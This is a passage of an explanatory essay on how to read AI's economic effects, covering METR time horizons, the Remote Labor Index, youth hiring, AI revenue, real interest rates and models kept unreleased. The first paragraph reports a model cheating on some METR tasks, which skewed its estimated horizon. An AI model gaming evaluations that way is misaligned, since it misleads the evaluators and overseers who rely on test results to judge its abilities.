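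When a test has few hard tasks, the testers' small decisions affect the results more. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

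Individual successes show that the best models can go well beyond these tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. But employers need to know how often a model would fail at work of similar length, and individual successes don't show that.

Time horizons are also a weak guide to how well AI does work outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, AI was no more likely to fail at projects that took people longer. In minutes, it could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. METR would need much longer tasks to detect when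 that happens.

### Hiring and revenue

The shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI widened in American payroll data in the year to June 2026. Such a shortfall can be an early sign of wider job losses, but it comes too late to help the graduates who can't find a first job, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

Slow wage growth may also be an early warning. US hourly wages rose only 3% in the year to November, the smallest gain in almost six years, although unemployment was low and employers usually raise pay faster when workers are scarce. AI may be holding wages down by making workers easier to replace, but weak hiring for any reason could also slow wage growth.

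AI companies' revenue should move before employment does, because a firm has to buy AI before it can replace anyone with it. That revenue almost quadrupled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. But companies pay for AI that helps staff as well as AI that replaces them, so revenue is better evidence that large effects are possible than that jobs will disappear. It also leaves out free use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

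### What interest rates reveal about investors' expectations

If investors expected AI to make the economy grow very fast, real interest rates should rise years before the growth itself. A real interest rate is the rate left after subtracting expected inflation. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains the reasoning. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save. Economists often write this as

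*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of spending per person, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, and *γ* how quickly extra spending loses its value to them. If *γ* is 1, each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans mean either that advanced AI is a long way off or that markets are badly wrong. In May 2023 the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used it as evidence against such AI arriving within 20 years.

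Low real interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of fast growth, but weak evidence that they don't see a moderate chance of it. Suppose investors were sure that growth would be 2% a year for ten years and then 10% for twenty. With *γ* at 1, the 30-year real rate would be about five points higher than if they expected 2% throughout, and a bond that pays out in 30 years would be worth 78% less. If they gave the fast growth only a 20% chance, the bond would be worth about 16% less, and the 30-year rate would rise by less than 0.6 points, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. The median expert gave roughly that 20% chance to broad automation by 2039, so investors could agree with the experts and still accept a low rate.

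It is also disputed whether advanced AI would raise or lower interest rates. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, the rate on safe loans falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). One possible reason is that people who fear losing their wages save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. For example, people who expected AI to produce drugs that prolong life might save to afford them.

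The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.04% in early December 2026. If investors expect inflation to average 2.5%, the real rate is about 2.5%, somewhat higher than the 30-year real rate in 2023. But inflation was getting worse, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate, and companies were borrowing to build data centres. These factors explain a modest rise even if no one expects explosive growth.

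### Models the public can't see

These indicators depend mostly on models that people outside the laboratories can use. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026 but did not release a model of that class, Fable, to the public until 9 June, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index followed in July. So when managers read in mid-2026 that AI still failed at more than 95% of freelance projects, Anthropic already had a much stronger class of model. METR's regular time-horizon page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only public models, and METR may measure them late or skip them.

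The delay matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, keeping a model inside a company for six months makes the public figure too low by a factor of about three. At the older pace, the factor would be 1.8. A high public score still shows that the laboratories have at least that much ability, but a low one may be out of date.

Some uses of internal models would not affect the public indicators. AI that speeds up its developer's research earns no revenue and displaces no one outside the company, and investors can't respond to progress they don't know about. Sarma and colleagues propose reassessing assumptions again if AI automates more than half of AI research. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of code changes and productivity, which they could share with regulators through a trusted intermediary. These records would need careful interpretation,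 because companies may have to automate more of their research just to keep up their present pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled shows that outsiders can obtain some of this information, though the company redacted much of it.

### Readings that would favour each view

The dispute between the gradual and abrupt views is mostly about what would follow a high score on the Remote Labor Index, so a high score alone would not settle it. Suppose the best score passes 80%, which would take one more doubling. The table shows what would favour each view over the next year. The thresholds are rough judgements.

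| Indicator | Favours gradual effects | Favours abrupt effects |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers' shortfall in exposed jobs | Grows by 5 points or less | Grows by 10 points or more |
| Prices of freelance work like that in the index | Fall by less than a quarter | Halve |
| AI companies' revenue | Doubles at most | Triples or more |
| Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work | No model meets the standard | Several models meet it |
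| 30-year real interest rate | Changes by less than 1 point | Rises by 2 points or more |

The shortfall grew by four points in the year to June 2026, so another five would continue the trend, while ten would be a clear break from it. In the bond example, a two-point rise in the real rate would mean investors put the chance of fast growth at nearly 60%. The interest rate should still get the least weight, since economists disagree about which way AI would push it.

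The indicators are most informative in combination. If revenue tripled but young workers' shortfall stayed the same, AI would probably be helping staff more than replacing them. If the shortfall grew by ten points while the index stalled at 45%, a recession or employers' expectations would be a more likely cause than new AI abilities. A stall would also favour the gradual view, because it would suggest that the remaining projects are much harder to automate. But if the index passed 80% and hiring, prices and revenue then stayed on the gradual side of the table for two or three years, it would be much harder to argue that AI's abilities alone can cause abrupt change.
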